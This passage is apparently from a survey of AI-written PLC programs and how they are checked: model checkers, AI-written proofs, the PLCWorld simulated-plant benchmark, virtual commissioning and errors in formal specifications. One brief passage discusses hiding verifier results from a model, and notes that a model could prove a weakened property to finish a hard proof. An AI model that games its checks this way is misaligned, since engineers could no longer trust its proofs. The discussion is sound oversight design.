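One of the 65 tasks, from a coking refinery, shows a repair in detail. If the flow is low, the program should set a controller to 500. If the flow transmitter is faulty, it should set the controller to 2500, and the fault takes priority when both conditions hold. The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC did not compile. The one from Agents4PLC compiled, but it assigned the value for a fault first and the value for low flow second, in effect like this:

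```
IF TransmitterFault THEN
    Setpoint := 2500;
END_IF;
IF LowFlow THEN
    Setpoint := 500;
END_IF;
```

When both conditions hold, the second assignment overwrites the first, and the controller receives 500. Tu and colleagues found this by reading the source code, without running it. The mistake has the same form as the one in the fill-valve program, and a model checker would find it if given the property "whenever the transmitter is faulty, the setpoint is 2500". Agents4PLC had a model checker in its loop, yet the mistake reached the final program, so either no such property was specified or the checker did not reach a result on it.

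SemaPLC's first version was wrong in a different way, because it used 2500 for both conditions. During the live test, the system forced the low-flow signal on and read 2500 instead of the expected 500. The mismatch pointed to the value the program passed to the controller. The model changed the program to choose that value according to the cause, and the system recompiled and retested it. The new version gave the right value in both the low-flow and fault tests.

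For this repair, one well-chosen test was as useful as a counterexample, and the model needed no formal property to use it. But a test covers only the situations that a person or the model thinks to try. It might therefore be sensible to let the model repair its program with quick tests, then have a verifier check the finished version against properties written by an engineer. This would also keep the verifier's results from the model, so its repairs could not drift towards errors the verifier misses.

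### Proofs written by AI

Model checkers search for a proof automatically and fail when the search becomes too large. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program checks every step. Anyone relying on the result needs to trust the checker and understand the statement that was proved, but doesn't need to trust the proof's author. The method therefore suits language models, which can be creative but unreliable.

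AI systems already write such proofs for general software. *Maestro* (2026) uses the same team of AI agents to prove mathematical theorems and to write verified code in Lean, so advances in one area can help in the other. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) covers AI-written proofs for a compiler. It also mentions a project by Swamy that used language models to produce 10,000 lines of code and proof in F*, a language for verified programming.

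*ExVerus* (2026) also uses counterexamples. It has a language model write proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. When Verus rejects a proof, the model writes a query for an SMT solver, which looks for specific values that show what went wrong. The system uses those values to repair the proof without changing the program.

There seems to be no comparable published work on PLC programs yet. If someone did it, the first benefit could be for programs that defeat k-induction, like the one with two counters that count the same pulses up to eight. Call the counts a and b. A language model could propose the fact that the induction step lacked, a = b, and a solver would then check three things:

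1. Both counts start at zero, so a = b at the start.
2. If a = b before a scan, both counts change in the same way, so a = b afterwards.
3. If a = b, the two outputs agree.

Together, these checks prove the property for any number of scans. If the model proposed a ≤ b instead, the first two checks would succeed and the third would fail, because a could be 6 while b is 8. A bad suggestion wastes some computing time but cannot produce a false proof. With enough good suggestions, engineers might prove properties of programs that are too large for automatic search, including some functions in CERN's access system that the checker could not finish checking.

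An ST compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness would deal with compiler bugs, because a property proved about the source program would also hold for the code the controller executes.

Before either is possible, someone has to define precisely what ST means, including the cases the IEC standard leaves open and how timers behave when a scan overruns. Engineers would also have to settle the property to be proved before the model starts work and forbid unproved assumptions, since the easiest way to finish a hard proof is to prove something weaker. A model that changed "the valve closes whenever the tank is full" to "the valve closes whenever the tank is full and nobody is pressing start" could prove the faulty fill-valve program correct, apart from the emergency stop.

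## Tests of AI-written programs in simulated plants

Most of the checks in these experiments looked only at a program's signals. A machine can still fail when the signals look right, because sending a command does not complete the operation. *PLCWorld*, a benchmark from October 2026, illustrates this with a gripper that has to grasp a workpiece and lift it. In simplified form, the program might be:

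```
Grip := TRUE;
Wait(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := Wait.Q;
```

`Wait` is a timer that turns on its output `Q` after 150 milliseconds. The commands come in the right order, and a model checker could prove that the lift never starts before the timer has finished. In one of the benchmark's tasks, though, a gripper may take 100 to 200 milliseconds to close. The program works if the gripper takes 120 milliseconds, but if it takes 180, the lift goes up and leaves the workpiece behind.

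Changing the last line to `Lift := Holding;`, where `Holding` is a sensor signal from the gripper, fixes the program however long the gripper takes to close. A model checker would have found the error if someone had given it the property "the lift moves only while the gripper is holding". In a simulated plant, nobody has to foresee this mistake, because the test only has to check where the workpiece ended up.

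### Closing the loop

*PLCWorld* runs an ST program and a simulated plant in turn, one scan at a time:

```
(Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ; Δt)
Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, Yₜ, θₜ, Δt)
Xₜ₊₁ = H(Pₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)
```

The first line is the program, which computes the outputs Y and new stored values from the inputs X and its current stored values C. The second line is the plant. P contains the positions of devices and workpieces, and F updates them over one scan interval Δt, given the outputs Y. θ stands for conditions that the program does not control, such as how fast the gripper closes or when a job request arrives. In the third line, H computes the sensor readings at the start of the next scan.

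Here, the `Holding` input turns on only after the gripper has closed on a workpiece, whereas CycleBench uses preset inputs and the model checkers leave inputs unrestricted.

To design realistic tasks, the researchers studied 2,201 files from industrial automation projects, including PLC programs, wiring drawings and manuals. They invented 100 new tasks, half about moving devices and half about handling materials. An easy task involves one function, such as pushing a product out of its pocket without disturbing the others. A medium task links several functions in one job. In a hard task, independent jobs such as assembly, inspection and rework share equipment such as a turning table. Most tasks run under several conditions, such as a fast and a slow gripper, which gives 473 task-condition pairs. The model receives the permitted ranges but not the values used in the test.

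A case counts as a success if the plant reaches the required state before the deadline, with the required events in the right order. Safety violations are scored separately, so a program can succeed and still break a safety rule. Violations include turning on commands that must never be on together and allowing movements that an interlock should have blocked.

### Success and safety

Each model wrote three programs for every task, without tools or feedback. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with violations as a share of the cases that ran:

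| Tasks | Succeeded | Had a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Motion control, easy | 73.33% | 1.67% |
| Motion control, medium | 75.58% | 7.05% |
| Motion control, hard | 15.97% | 65.12% |
| Material handling, easy | 97.83% | 0% |
| Material handling, medium | 93.06% | 1.77% |
| Material handling, hard | 27.87% | 32.24% |

Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium ones and 24.51% of hard ones. Sharing equipment between jobs may explain only part of the drop, because the hard motion-control tasks also have 128 input and output signals on average, compared with nine for the easy ones.

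Sixteen of GPT-5.5's 889 successful cases included a safety violation, as did 71 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 758 (about one in eleven). A test that checked only whether the job was finished would have passed all 87 of these cases.

In *PLCWorld*, the older GPT-4o succeeded in 2.18% of cases and the newer GPT-5.5 in 62.65%, a much larger gap than in CycleBench, where GPT-5.5 led by about 12 percentage points. Most of GPT-4o's programs did not reach the simulation. Among the cases that did run, GPT-4o succeeded in only 14%, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. Newer models therefore seem to have improved at controlling machines as well as at writing code that compiles, and models stronger than GPT-5.5 may do better on the hard tasks.

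Programs rarely failed just because they were slow. Across all the systems tested, 3,331 cases ran and ended in failure, a violation or both. In 2,429 of them, the program had not properly completed the task by the deadline. Doubling the final deadline allowed only 45 of those 2,429 to succeed.

### The execution gap

The researchers also measured how often a program passes an earlier check and then goes wrong in the plant. They call this the execution gap. If A is the set of cases whose programs passed the check, F the set of failed cases and W the set of cases with a safety violation, then:

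```
execution gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|
```

With one run of direct requests to GPT-5.5, programs covering 459 cases passed the check, and 180 of those cases went wrong, a gap of 39.22%. The researchers compared this run with adapted versions of the four generate-and-verify systems, all using GPT-5.5:

| System | Succeeded | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 61.10% | 39.22% |
| AutoPLC | 63.00% | 40.69% |
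| LLM4PLC | 57.93% | 44.35% |
| SemaPLC | 55.39% | 45.53% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% | 48.84% |

The interface check behind these figures confirms that a program can be parsed, declares the right inputs and outputs, does not write to its inputs and uses only supported features. It does not involve a compiler or formal verification, so the table does not show that 40% or more of formally verified programs fail. The researchers decided against using the MATIEC compiler as the common check because it rejected 31 of their own 100 reference programs, in every case because of the notation for number types.

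The table also does not show that the four systems make programs worse. Each ran only once per task, and the differences from the direct run are small enough that the choice of tasks could explain them. The researchers also had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its paper because the published code was incomplete, and they left out LLM4PLC's human feedback. Still, the four systems brought no consistent benefit over a direct request, and on a sample of 18 tasks they typically used about three to 45 times as much text. None of them received feedback from the simulated plant while writing, so the experiment did not test whether such feedback would help.

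Agents4PLC's own formal checks give a better idea of what verification contributed. This table sorts its 100 programs by the result of those checks:

| Result of the formal check | Programs | Successful cases | Cases with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 |
| A property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 |
| Proofs empty, because the situation never arises | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 |
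| Out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 |

Programs that failed the check did as well in the simulated plant as programs that passed it. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that many of the reported violations were false alarms. An AI agent had written the properties being checked, and the checker could choose sensor readings that no real plant would produce.

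Every safety violation occurred in a program whose check had timed out. The checker probably finished mainly on simple programs, which were the least likely to be dangerous. It had two minutes for each attempt, and an engineer verifying a real interlock could allow much longer.

### A misreading shared by code and properties

The three failed cases among the proved programs all came from one program. It was supposed to make a gripper release the workpiece it was already holding, so that the workpiece landed on a receiver that was ready for it. The input X22 turns on when the receiver has received the workpiece. Agents4PLC treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, and wrote a program that opens the gripper only when X22 is on.

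That program could never finish. It opened the gripper only after X22 turned on, but X22 turns on only after the workpiece reaches the receiver, and the workpiece can't get there until the gripper opens. In all three test conditions, the gripper stayed closed for the full 1,600 scans.

Agents4PLC had also generated the properties for the formal check, and they contained the same misreading. One required X22 to be on whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the task was complete. The program satisfied this property, but a correct program, which opens the gripper while X22 is still off, would have violated it.

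The checker did not detect the deadlock because its model did not include the plant. X22 could turn on at any moment without a cause, and in those runs the gripper opened. Even a reachability property, that the gripper can open, would have held. A stronger property, that the gripper opens even if X22 stays off, would have failed. But someone who believes that X22 means "ready" has no reason to write that property, and would regard the counterexample as correct behaviour.

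This program broke no safety rule, and anyone watching the machine would have seen that it was stuck. The opposite misreading could be worse, because a program that took a "received" signal from the previous workpiece as permission to release the next one might drop a part onto an occupied receiver. This case shows that a proof can be valid despite a shared misreading, but a single case can't show how common such misreadings are.

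The task description had included the meaning of X22, but in real projects a model may have less information. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026), an AI assistant programmed a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. It had the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and existing programs, but it could not tell from these how the machine was laid out or what its signals meant. The researchers had to explain where the magazines were, which sensor value meant that a magazine was loaded, and in which order the discs passed the actuators. Kersting and Benndorf conclude that finding out whether such code works requires expert review or tests with real hardware.

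### How reliable is the simulated plant?

A simulator can reject correct programs and accept faulty ones, so the *PLCWorld* researchers tested theirs. Four automation practitioners reviewed all the task descriptions, and the researchers revised 18. The reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases without a violation. So did 72 alternative programs that solved the tasks in other permitted ways, which is some evidence that the scoring does not favour one design. The researchers also wrote 542 programs with deliberate errors. Each broke the intended rule under at least one condition, though some ran without trouble under others.

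They then ran AI-written programs both in their own ST runtime and in code compiled with MATIEC. The success and safety verdicts matched in all 5,570 cases compared. Both runs used the same simulated plant, so a mistake in the plant would have affected both equally.

Nobody has compared that simulated plant with measurements from physical equipment. It models response times, positions and who or what is holding a workpiece, but not contact forces or bending, so it would not show a smooth part slipping out of worn jaws. It also checks only the safety rules listed in each task, so a run without violations is not evidence about other hazards.

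### Virtual commissioning

Industry has used similar simulations for years under the name virtual commissioning. Engineers connect the control program to a simulation of the machine and run the tests they would otherwise do on site. They can use a simulated controller or the real one. A test with the real controller also exercises the compiler and the firmware, which a proof about the source code does not cover.

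Virtual commissioning can catch many errors before the equipment exists. Kuhn, May and colleagues (2022), in *Towards narrowing the reality gap in electromechanical systems*, cite an estimate that it corrects up to 70% of software errors. In interviews for *Economic Justification of Virtual Commissioning in Automation Industry* (Shahim and Møller, 2016), staff at Danish automation companies reported halving the hours spent on site and cutting one start-up phase from four months to three. They had no exact figures for the cost of building the models. A company with an interest in selling virtual commissioning initiated the study, so its numbers are best treated as favourable examples.

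The effort of creating models seems to be the main limit on the method. *Virtual Commissioning and the Use of Extended Reality and Automated Testing* (Kunz, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 30 practitioners in Germany, mostly from large companies. Just over half used virtual commissioning, and most of those used it rarely or occasionally. The most common obstacle, named by 89%, was the effort of creating models. Engineers usually run the tests by hand and concentrate on the parts of the program they consider critical, so it is often unclear how much of the program they have covered.

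AI may reduce this effort, much of which goes into matching each PLC variable to the right sensor or motor in the virtual machine. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that suggest these matches and write scripts to create simulated components, and reports a trial on a laboratory production line. An engineer would need to check the matches carefully when AI has also written the control program. If the program and the matches both wrongly treated X22 as a "ready" signal, the virtual gripper would open on time but the real one would stay closed.

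Simulated machines also tend to work better than real ones. Kuhn and colleagues, from BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, point out that simulated components have no faults by default, so engineers do not see how the program responds to a malfunction. They compared a virtual model with 22 minutes of data from a real battery-cell production line. A pneumatic lifter on the line took 1.2 seconds to leave its lower position after the command to rise, and 1.3 seconds to leave the upper one. For about 0.3 seconds, a stopper signalled that it was neither open nor closed. The line kept working, but a program that treated "not open" as "closed" would have been wrong during that time.

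Such delays and faults are the situations that matter most for a trip or an interlock. Engineers can add them to the model, including a dirty camera's false readings, but this takes more work, and the test still covers only the faults that someone chose to include.

### Proving properties of controller and plant together

Simulation follows one run at a time. If the gripper test uses closing times of 100, 120 and 140 milliseconds, the program with the 150-millisecond wait passes every time. A model checker can instead treat the plant as part of the transition system and let the closing time take any value from 100 to 200. It can then check a property about the machine itself:

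```
AG ( LiftRaised → WorkpieceHeld )
```

For the fixed-wait program, it would return a counterexample in which the gripper closes slowly. For the corrected version, it could prove that the lift never rises without the workpiece for any closing time in the range. It could also find the deadlock in the X22 program if given the property that the workpiece eventually reaches the receiver.

Buzhinsky and Vyatkin (2019), in *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking*, checked an elevator controller with and without a model of the plant. One requirement was that the doors stay closed while the car is between floors. Without the plant model, the model checker could immediately find a violation in which a door sensor read "open" even though the controller had never opened the door. With the plant model included, the requirement held.

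The method can also establish that something might never happen, which no finite simulation can do. For example, this controller always sent the car up when it was at floor 2 and both other floors had called it, so someone on floor 1 could wait forever if calls kept coming from above.

The drawback is computing time, which grew with the number of floors, as the table shows. The table also gives results for a method that needs less computing time, in which a model checker generates test runs and the requirements are checked only on those runs. To see what the tests missed, Buzhinsky and Vyatkin included four false requirements for each floor.

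| Floors | States | Full check | Generated tests | False requirements the tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 80 s | 16 s | 1 of 24 |
| 9 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 166 s | 35 s | 2 of 36 |
| 12 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 3,512 s | 77 s | 1 of 48 |
| 15 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | no result after 12 hours | 183 s | 2 of 60 |

These models were written by hand. When the models were translated automatically from simplified ST, which is closer to what checking AI-written code would require, the full check already ran out of time at 12 floors. The tests did less well on a second machine, an arm that picks up workpieces with pneumatic cylinders. With four horizontal cylinders, the tests took under a minute but missed 16 of 44 false requirements, and the full check again exceeded 12 hours. Faster computers and newer checkers would raise these limits but would not eliminate state explosion.

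Someone also has to write the plant model in a formal language, which takes different skills from building a simulation. The elevator model moves in whole steps, one per second. A coarser model is easier to check, but it may leave out a delay that causes an accident.

Adding a plant model also narrows what a proof covers. If the model assumes that the gripper always closes within 200 milliseconds, the proof no longer applies once wear slows closing to 300. A proof that allows any sensor reading at any time does not depend on the equipment behaving normally, so it is a better basis for a safety trip. A plant model is more useful for sequences such as grasping and lifting, which the program cannot finish unless the machine responds.

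## The specifications that checking needs, and how they go wrong

The proof covered only one property of the corrected fill-valve program, that it closes the valve whenever the tank is full or someone has hit the emergency stop. A usable specification needs several more properties, and the table gives one example of each kind of requirement. As before, S, H, E and V stand for start, high level, emergency stop and an open valve. The formulas refer only to values at the end of a scan, so they leave out the `end` marker.

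| Kind | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The fill valve and the drain valve are never open together. | `AG ¬(V ∧ Drain)` |
| Priority | A full tank or an emergency stop overrides the start button. | `AG( S ∧ (H ∨ E) → ¬V )` |
| Start-up and reset | After power-up or an emergency stop, the valve stays closed until someone presses reset. | `AG( (PowerUp ∨ E) → A[¬V W (Reset ∧ ¬E)] )` |
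| Timing | If the valve has not confirmed within 2 seconds that it is closed, the alarm is on. | `AG( n ≥ 200 → Alarm )` |
| Sensor fault | If the level sensor reports a fault, the valve is closed. | `AG( Fault → ¬V )` |
| Progress | Pressing start opens the valve if the tank is not full and nobody has hit the emergency stop. | `AG( S ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬E → V )` |
| Plant assumption | When the tank is full, the high-level signal is on. | `AG( TankFull → H )` |

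`W` ("weak until") means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if that never happens. The counter n is the number of consecutive 10-millisecond scans in which the program has commanded the valve to close but the valve's position switch has not confirmed it.

Checking the program cannot show whether the plant assumption is true, because the program does not affect the sensor. An engineer has to inspect and test the equipment to establish whether it is true.

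The corrected program satisfies the priority requirement but not the reset requirement, because pressing start alone reopens the valve after an emergency stop. No program could satisfy every formula in the table, because if someone presses start while the sensor reports a fault, the progress formula requires an open valve and the fault formula requires a closed one. The progress and reset formulas conflict in the same way. Each formula looks reasonable by itself, but an engineer has to decide which exceptions to add to the progress requirement.

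### From engineers' documents to properties

Plants rarely have requirements in this form. Engineers often record shutdown logic in a cause-and-effect table, which might look like this for the tank:

| Cause | Close fill valve | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tank full | X | |
| Emergency stop | X | X |
| Sensor fault | X | X |

Each cross becomes one property, such as `AG( Fault → Alarm )`, so this table gives five. The table does not show whether the valve may reopen by itself when the cause disappears. The empty cell could mean either that a full tank must not sound the alarm or only that it need not.

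A safety requirements specification adds limits and deadlines. In IEC's pressure-vessel example, the sensor and the valve take up part of the 2 seconds allowed for opening the valve. If they need 1.6 seconds, the program has 0.4 seconds left, or 40 scans of 10 milliseconds. The property being checked has to use 0.4 seconds as its deadline.

Control narratives describe in prose how a section of a plant should work. The coking-refinery narrative in the tests by Tu and colleagues, where a transmitter fault takes priority over low flow, becomes two properties:

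```
AG( TransmitterFault → Setpoint = 2500 )
AG( LowFlow ∧ ¬TransmitterFault → Setpoint = 500 )
```

The `¬TransmitterFault` in the second line sets the priority. If the writer leaves it out, the two properties contradict each other whenever both conditions hold.

PLCverif's fill-in sentences cover many simple requirements. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) takes the idea further with a restricted form of English that it can translate into temporal logic. The valve's safety property could read:

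```
FillController shall always satisfy (HighLevel | EStop) => !Valve
```

According to Wang and colleagues, FRET has over 500 template keys and has been useful in aerospace, medical devices and industrial automation. Tu and colleagues cite a 2023 project that connected it to PLCverif, so a sentence written in FRET can be used to check a PLC program.

An engineer still has to rewrite each requirement in FRET's language and link its terms to variables in the program. FRET also cannot directly express some requirements, such as those that count events over time. Wang and colleagues found a linking mistake in an earlier verification that used NASA's tools on aerospace software. The earlier team had connected part of a requirement to the constant 0 instead of to an operation that adds 1, so the verifier did not check any case in which an input exceeded 50.

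Restricted English is useful because ordinary English is ambiguous even in short sentences. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step, the next step or at any later time. Each reading has its own formula, and only someone who knows the system can say which is right.

### How often specifications are wrong

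The best count of defects in PLC properties comes from the 117-task benchmark that Tu and colleagues used to score AI-written programs. Before they used it, PLC engineers audited the properties in three rounds and found defects in 43 tasks (37%). After a further review, the team had revised 53 tasks (45%).

The faults included wrong constants, thresholds that nothing in the task supported, duplicates, contradictions and tautologies. A tautology, such as `AG( V → (V ∨ S) )` for the fill valve, is true of every program, so any program would get credit for it. When properties contradict each other, every program fails at least one of them. The team also clarified requirements that were too vague to check.

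These properties were for small, self-contained tasks, and other researchers had already used the benchmark. A specification for a real plant is longer, but people who know the equipment may also check it more closely, so we can't assume the 37% applies there.

For accidents, the HSE study of 34 incidents that IEC cites comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the full breakdown by the phase of the project in which the primary cause arose, and the counts follow from the percentages:

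| Phase | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995, so all the incidents are more than thirty years old. HSE says the findings still apply. But it wrote the booklet to raise awareness and chose cases in which obvious precautions would have helped, which may not be typical. The figures are a good reason to take specifications seriously, but they are weak evidence of what share of today's failures bad specifications cause.

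### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, killing a pilot and a passenger. The braking logic had worked as specified. The official accident report, which Ladkin transcribed for the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the exact conditions in that logic.

An aircraft slows down with ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, and with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust. Both are dangerous in the air, so the A320's logic allowed them only when it judged the aircraft to be on the ground:

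```
Reversers allowed = LeftCompressed ∧ RightCompressed
Spoilers allowed  = (LeftCompressed ∧ RightCompressed)
                    ∨ (LeftWheel > 72 kt ∧ RightWheel > 72 kt)
```

`LeftCompressed` and `RightCompressed` mean that the shock absorber on the left or right main landing gear, respectively, is compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The crew could not override these conditions.

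The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, and had added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The pilots took this for a complete landing and set the reversers to full about four seconds later, but nothing happened. Because of the extra speed, the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds after first contact, when only 1,275 metres of runway remained.

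The spoilers and reversers then began to work. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed instead, followed about four seconds later. This was too late to stop on the wet surface, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, including the one to continue landing with a tailwind well above the limit. They also found that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes, so the logic was one contributor among several.

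A model checker could have proved that the reversers never deploy unless both shock absorbers are compressed, and that property held throughout the landing. The specification lacked a progress requirement about the aircraft itself, such as "after touchdown, the reversers deploy within two seconds of the pilot's command". Given that requirement and a plant model that allowed a landing on one wheel, a checker could have found the delay.

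The logic was also partly circular. Spoilers help put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, but one of the two conditions for raising them was that the weight was already there. The other condition, wheel speed, also had to be met on both sides. Allowing the reversers to deploy with the landing gear compressed on only one side would have shortened the delay, but a single faulty sensor could then have unlocked them in flight. Someone has to weigh those risks before a formal method can check the resulting logic.

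Similar mistakes occur in ordinary plants. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the process-safety book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, and the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

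### A broken wire at the fill valve

The fill valve has the same weakness, because the program sees only the sensor's signal. The argument that the tank will not overflow therefore has two parts:

```
AG( TankFull → H )     assumed about the sensor
AG( H → ¬V )           proved about the program
```

Together they imply that the valve is closed whenever the tank is full. Suppose the wire from the float switch breaks, and `HighLevel` reads false from then on. The operator presses start, the valve opens, and nothing closes it. Every property about the program still holds while the tank overflows, because the broken wire has made the first line false. The program cannot detect the break, because `HighLevel` also reads false when the tank isn't full.

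The first repair is to reverse the wiring, as electricians do with stop buttons. The new signal, `LevelOK`, is on only while the tank is below the mark and the circuit is intact, so a broken wire closes the valve. A float stuck in its lower position would still leave the signal on, so a second, separately wired switch higher up provides `BelowLimit`, which works the same way. The repaired specification is:

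```
AG( (¬LevelOK ∨ ¬BelowLimit ∨ E) → ¬V )
AG( (LevelOK ∧ ¬BelowLimit) → Alarm )
```

The second line covers contradictory readings. The level can't be above the upper mark and below the lower one at the same time, so if the switches indicate both, one of them or its wiring has failed.

The proof now depends on a weaker assumption, that at least one of the two signals is off when the level is above the upper mark. No single broken wire or stuck float can make that assumption false. But no alarm reveals a stuck upper switch while the lower one works, so someone has to test the upper switch from time to time.

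A language model cannot infer how a switch is wired from the instruction "close the valve when the tank is full." The model could request the wiring details, or the engineer could include them in the specification, but a verifier cannot supply them.

### How well AI translates requirements

Writing properties takes time and a skill few people have, which makes it tempting to leave the task to a language model. Researchers usually test how well a model does this by comparing its formulas with ones that experts have written or corrected.

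*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave models the harder task of finding the requirements themselves in 37 documents about drones and self-driving cars. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used newer models on texts that included short instructions for robots. The table also includes the aerospace requirements that Wang and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

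| Source of the requirements | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 112 aerospace requirements (Ma and colleagues) | GPT-4o, direct request | 43.8% |
| | Model fills in a fixed structure, rules write the formula | 88.4% |
| 603 properties in 37 documents (Li and colleagues) | Best model, direct request | 51.7% |
| | Best model, marking sentences first, then translating | 71.6% |
| 58 aerospace requirements (Wang and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two steps | 79.3% |
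| Short robot instructions, ambiguous ones removed or clarified (Saha and colleagues) | One model, direct request | 93.4% |
| | Several candidate formulas, compared and revised | 96.4% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend over time, and none of them involved PLC requirements. Still, the last two rows suggest that current models rarely fail on short, clear sentences. Very small models do worse. Andresel and colleagues tested four that a plant could run on its own computers to keep its documents private. The models translated between 7% and 69% of 70 requirements correctly without help.

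Long text is difficult partly because readers can disagree about what it means. Saha and colleagues ran two models at two randomness settings each, producing four formulas for each text. All four were equivalent for 87% of the robot instructions, which averaged nine words, but for only 25% of a set of Virginia driving laws, which averaged 273. After several rounds of comparison and revision, the researchers showed people one sequence of events that each final formula forbade. For 89 of 106 laws, a majority agreed that the law also forbade it. A formula must pass this test to be correct, but passing doesn't prove that it is.

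The main weakness was a lack of specific terms. One law lists several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely, but the formula reduced them all to the single term "aggressive driving", which a checker can do little with. A property that forbids an "unsafe state" of a reactor would have the same problem.

When a model misses a requirement, the verifier gives no warning, because it has nothing to check. In tests by Li and colleagues, one document contained 44 properties, and no model found more than 15 of them when asked directly. Models also invented details. A drone manual stated that a setting controls whether the drone points in the same direction as a lead vehicle or towards it. One model wrote formulas in which 0 and 1 stood for the two options, although the manual gave no such values.

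Engineers sometimes add what a document leaves out. In the aerospace requirements, the human team assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, although the document did not state this. Claude did not add that assumption.

**Errors in the reference answers.** The accuracy figures also depend on the experts' formulas. Saha and colleagues removed 18 pairs of sentences and formulas from four existing datasets because the formula was wrong, trivially true or false, or meant something different for runs that end. In two of the datasets, a further 60 pairs (31%) were ambiguous. For example, "first go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not forbid an earlier visit to B.

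One of the examples from Ma and colleagues also seems to have a faulty reference formula. In it, a navigation system should use a weighted average of two modules' angles "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses the ordinary "until", which also requires one of those events to happen eventually. If GPS never returned and the system never switched during a flight, the flight would violate the formula even if the software did everything right. GPT-4o's answer, which Ma and colleagues count as wrong, may well be the better reading. It requires the average whenever both modules are in use and neither event has occurred.

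In another of their examples, an output "will be set" in a certain mode. GPT-4o's version requires the output to be set immediately, while the reference version requires it to be set eventually. For a shutdown valve, "eventually" would allow a delay of an hour, so an engineer would have to add a deadline.

### When one model writes both the program and the properties

The stalled gripper in the simulated plant shows how a program and the properties it is checked against can contain the same misreading. The more often this happens, the weaker the check is.

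Suppose a model misreads 10 of 100 requirements when it writes a program. If it also writes the properties and repeats eight of those ten mistakes, the verifier can expose at most two of the errors. If someone else writes the properties and independently misreads 10% of the requirements, both will misread only one of those ten on average, and the verifier can expose the other nine. These numbers are illustrative, and the studies described here did not measure how often such mistakes overlap for control programs.

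Using a second model probably gives less independence than this calculation assumes. In CycleBench, different models tended to fail on the same tasks. A vague sentence can also mislead both a person and a model. The GSI project went further toward independence by using separate teams.

Using several models to turn a sentence into a property can correct slips, but it can't recover an intention that the sentence doesn't express. Saha and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Their method scored about three percentage points higher than a single request on each of two sets of clear sentences, but slightly lower (75.8% against 76.5%) on a set that still contained ambiguous ones.

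### Ways to catch a bad specification

**Showing examples to engineers.** Most engineers can't easily judge a formula, but they can judge a sequence of events. Suppose that two candidate properties for the fill valve differ in whether it must close in every scan in which the tank is full, or only in the scan in which the tank becomes full. A tool can search for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other:

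| Scan | Tank full | Start pressed | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | open |
| 2 | yes | no | closed |
| 3 | yes | yes | open |

An operator would see at once that scan 3 is unacceptable, which rules out the second reading. Saha and colleagues generate such runs automatically, but in their experiments a language model judged the runs during revision, and people saw only one run for each finished driving law. The results therefore don't show how many specification errors engineers would catch by reviewing runs.

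An explanation in plain English may not be enough. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for a property of a simple clock: when the minute reaches 59, it becomes 0 in the next state. ChatGPT returned this formula, in which `AX` means "in every possible next state", and also explained it correctly in words:

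```
AG( min = 59 → AX(min = 0) )
```

But the clock in the paper advances one second at a time, so the minute stays at 59 for sixty steps. The formula and the explanation both accurately expressed the request, which was itself mistaken. Bombarda and colleagues do not comment on the mistake, though running the model checker would have exposed it. Their paper is a proof of concept and does not measure whether users benefit.

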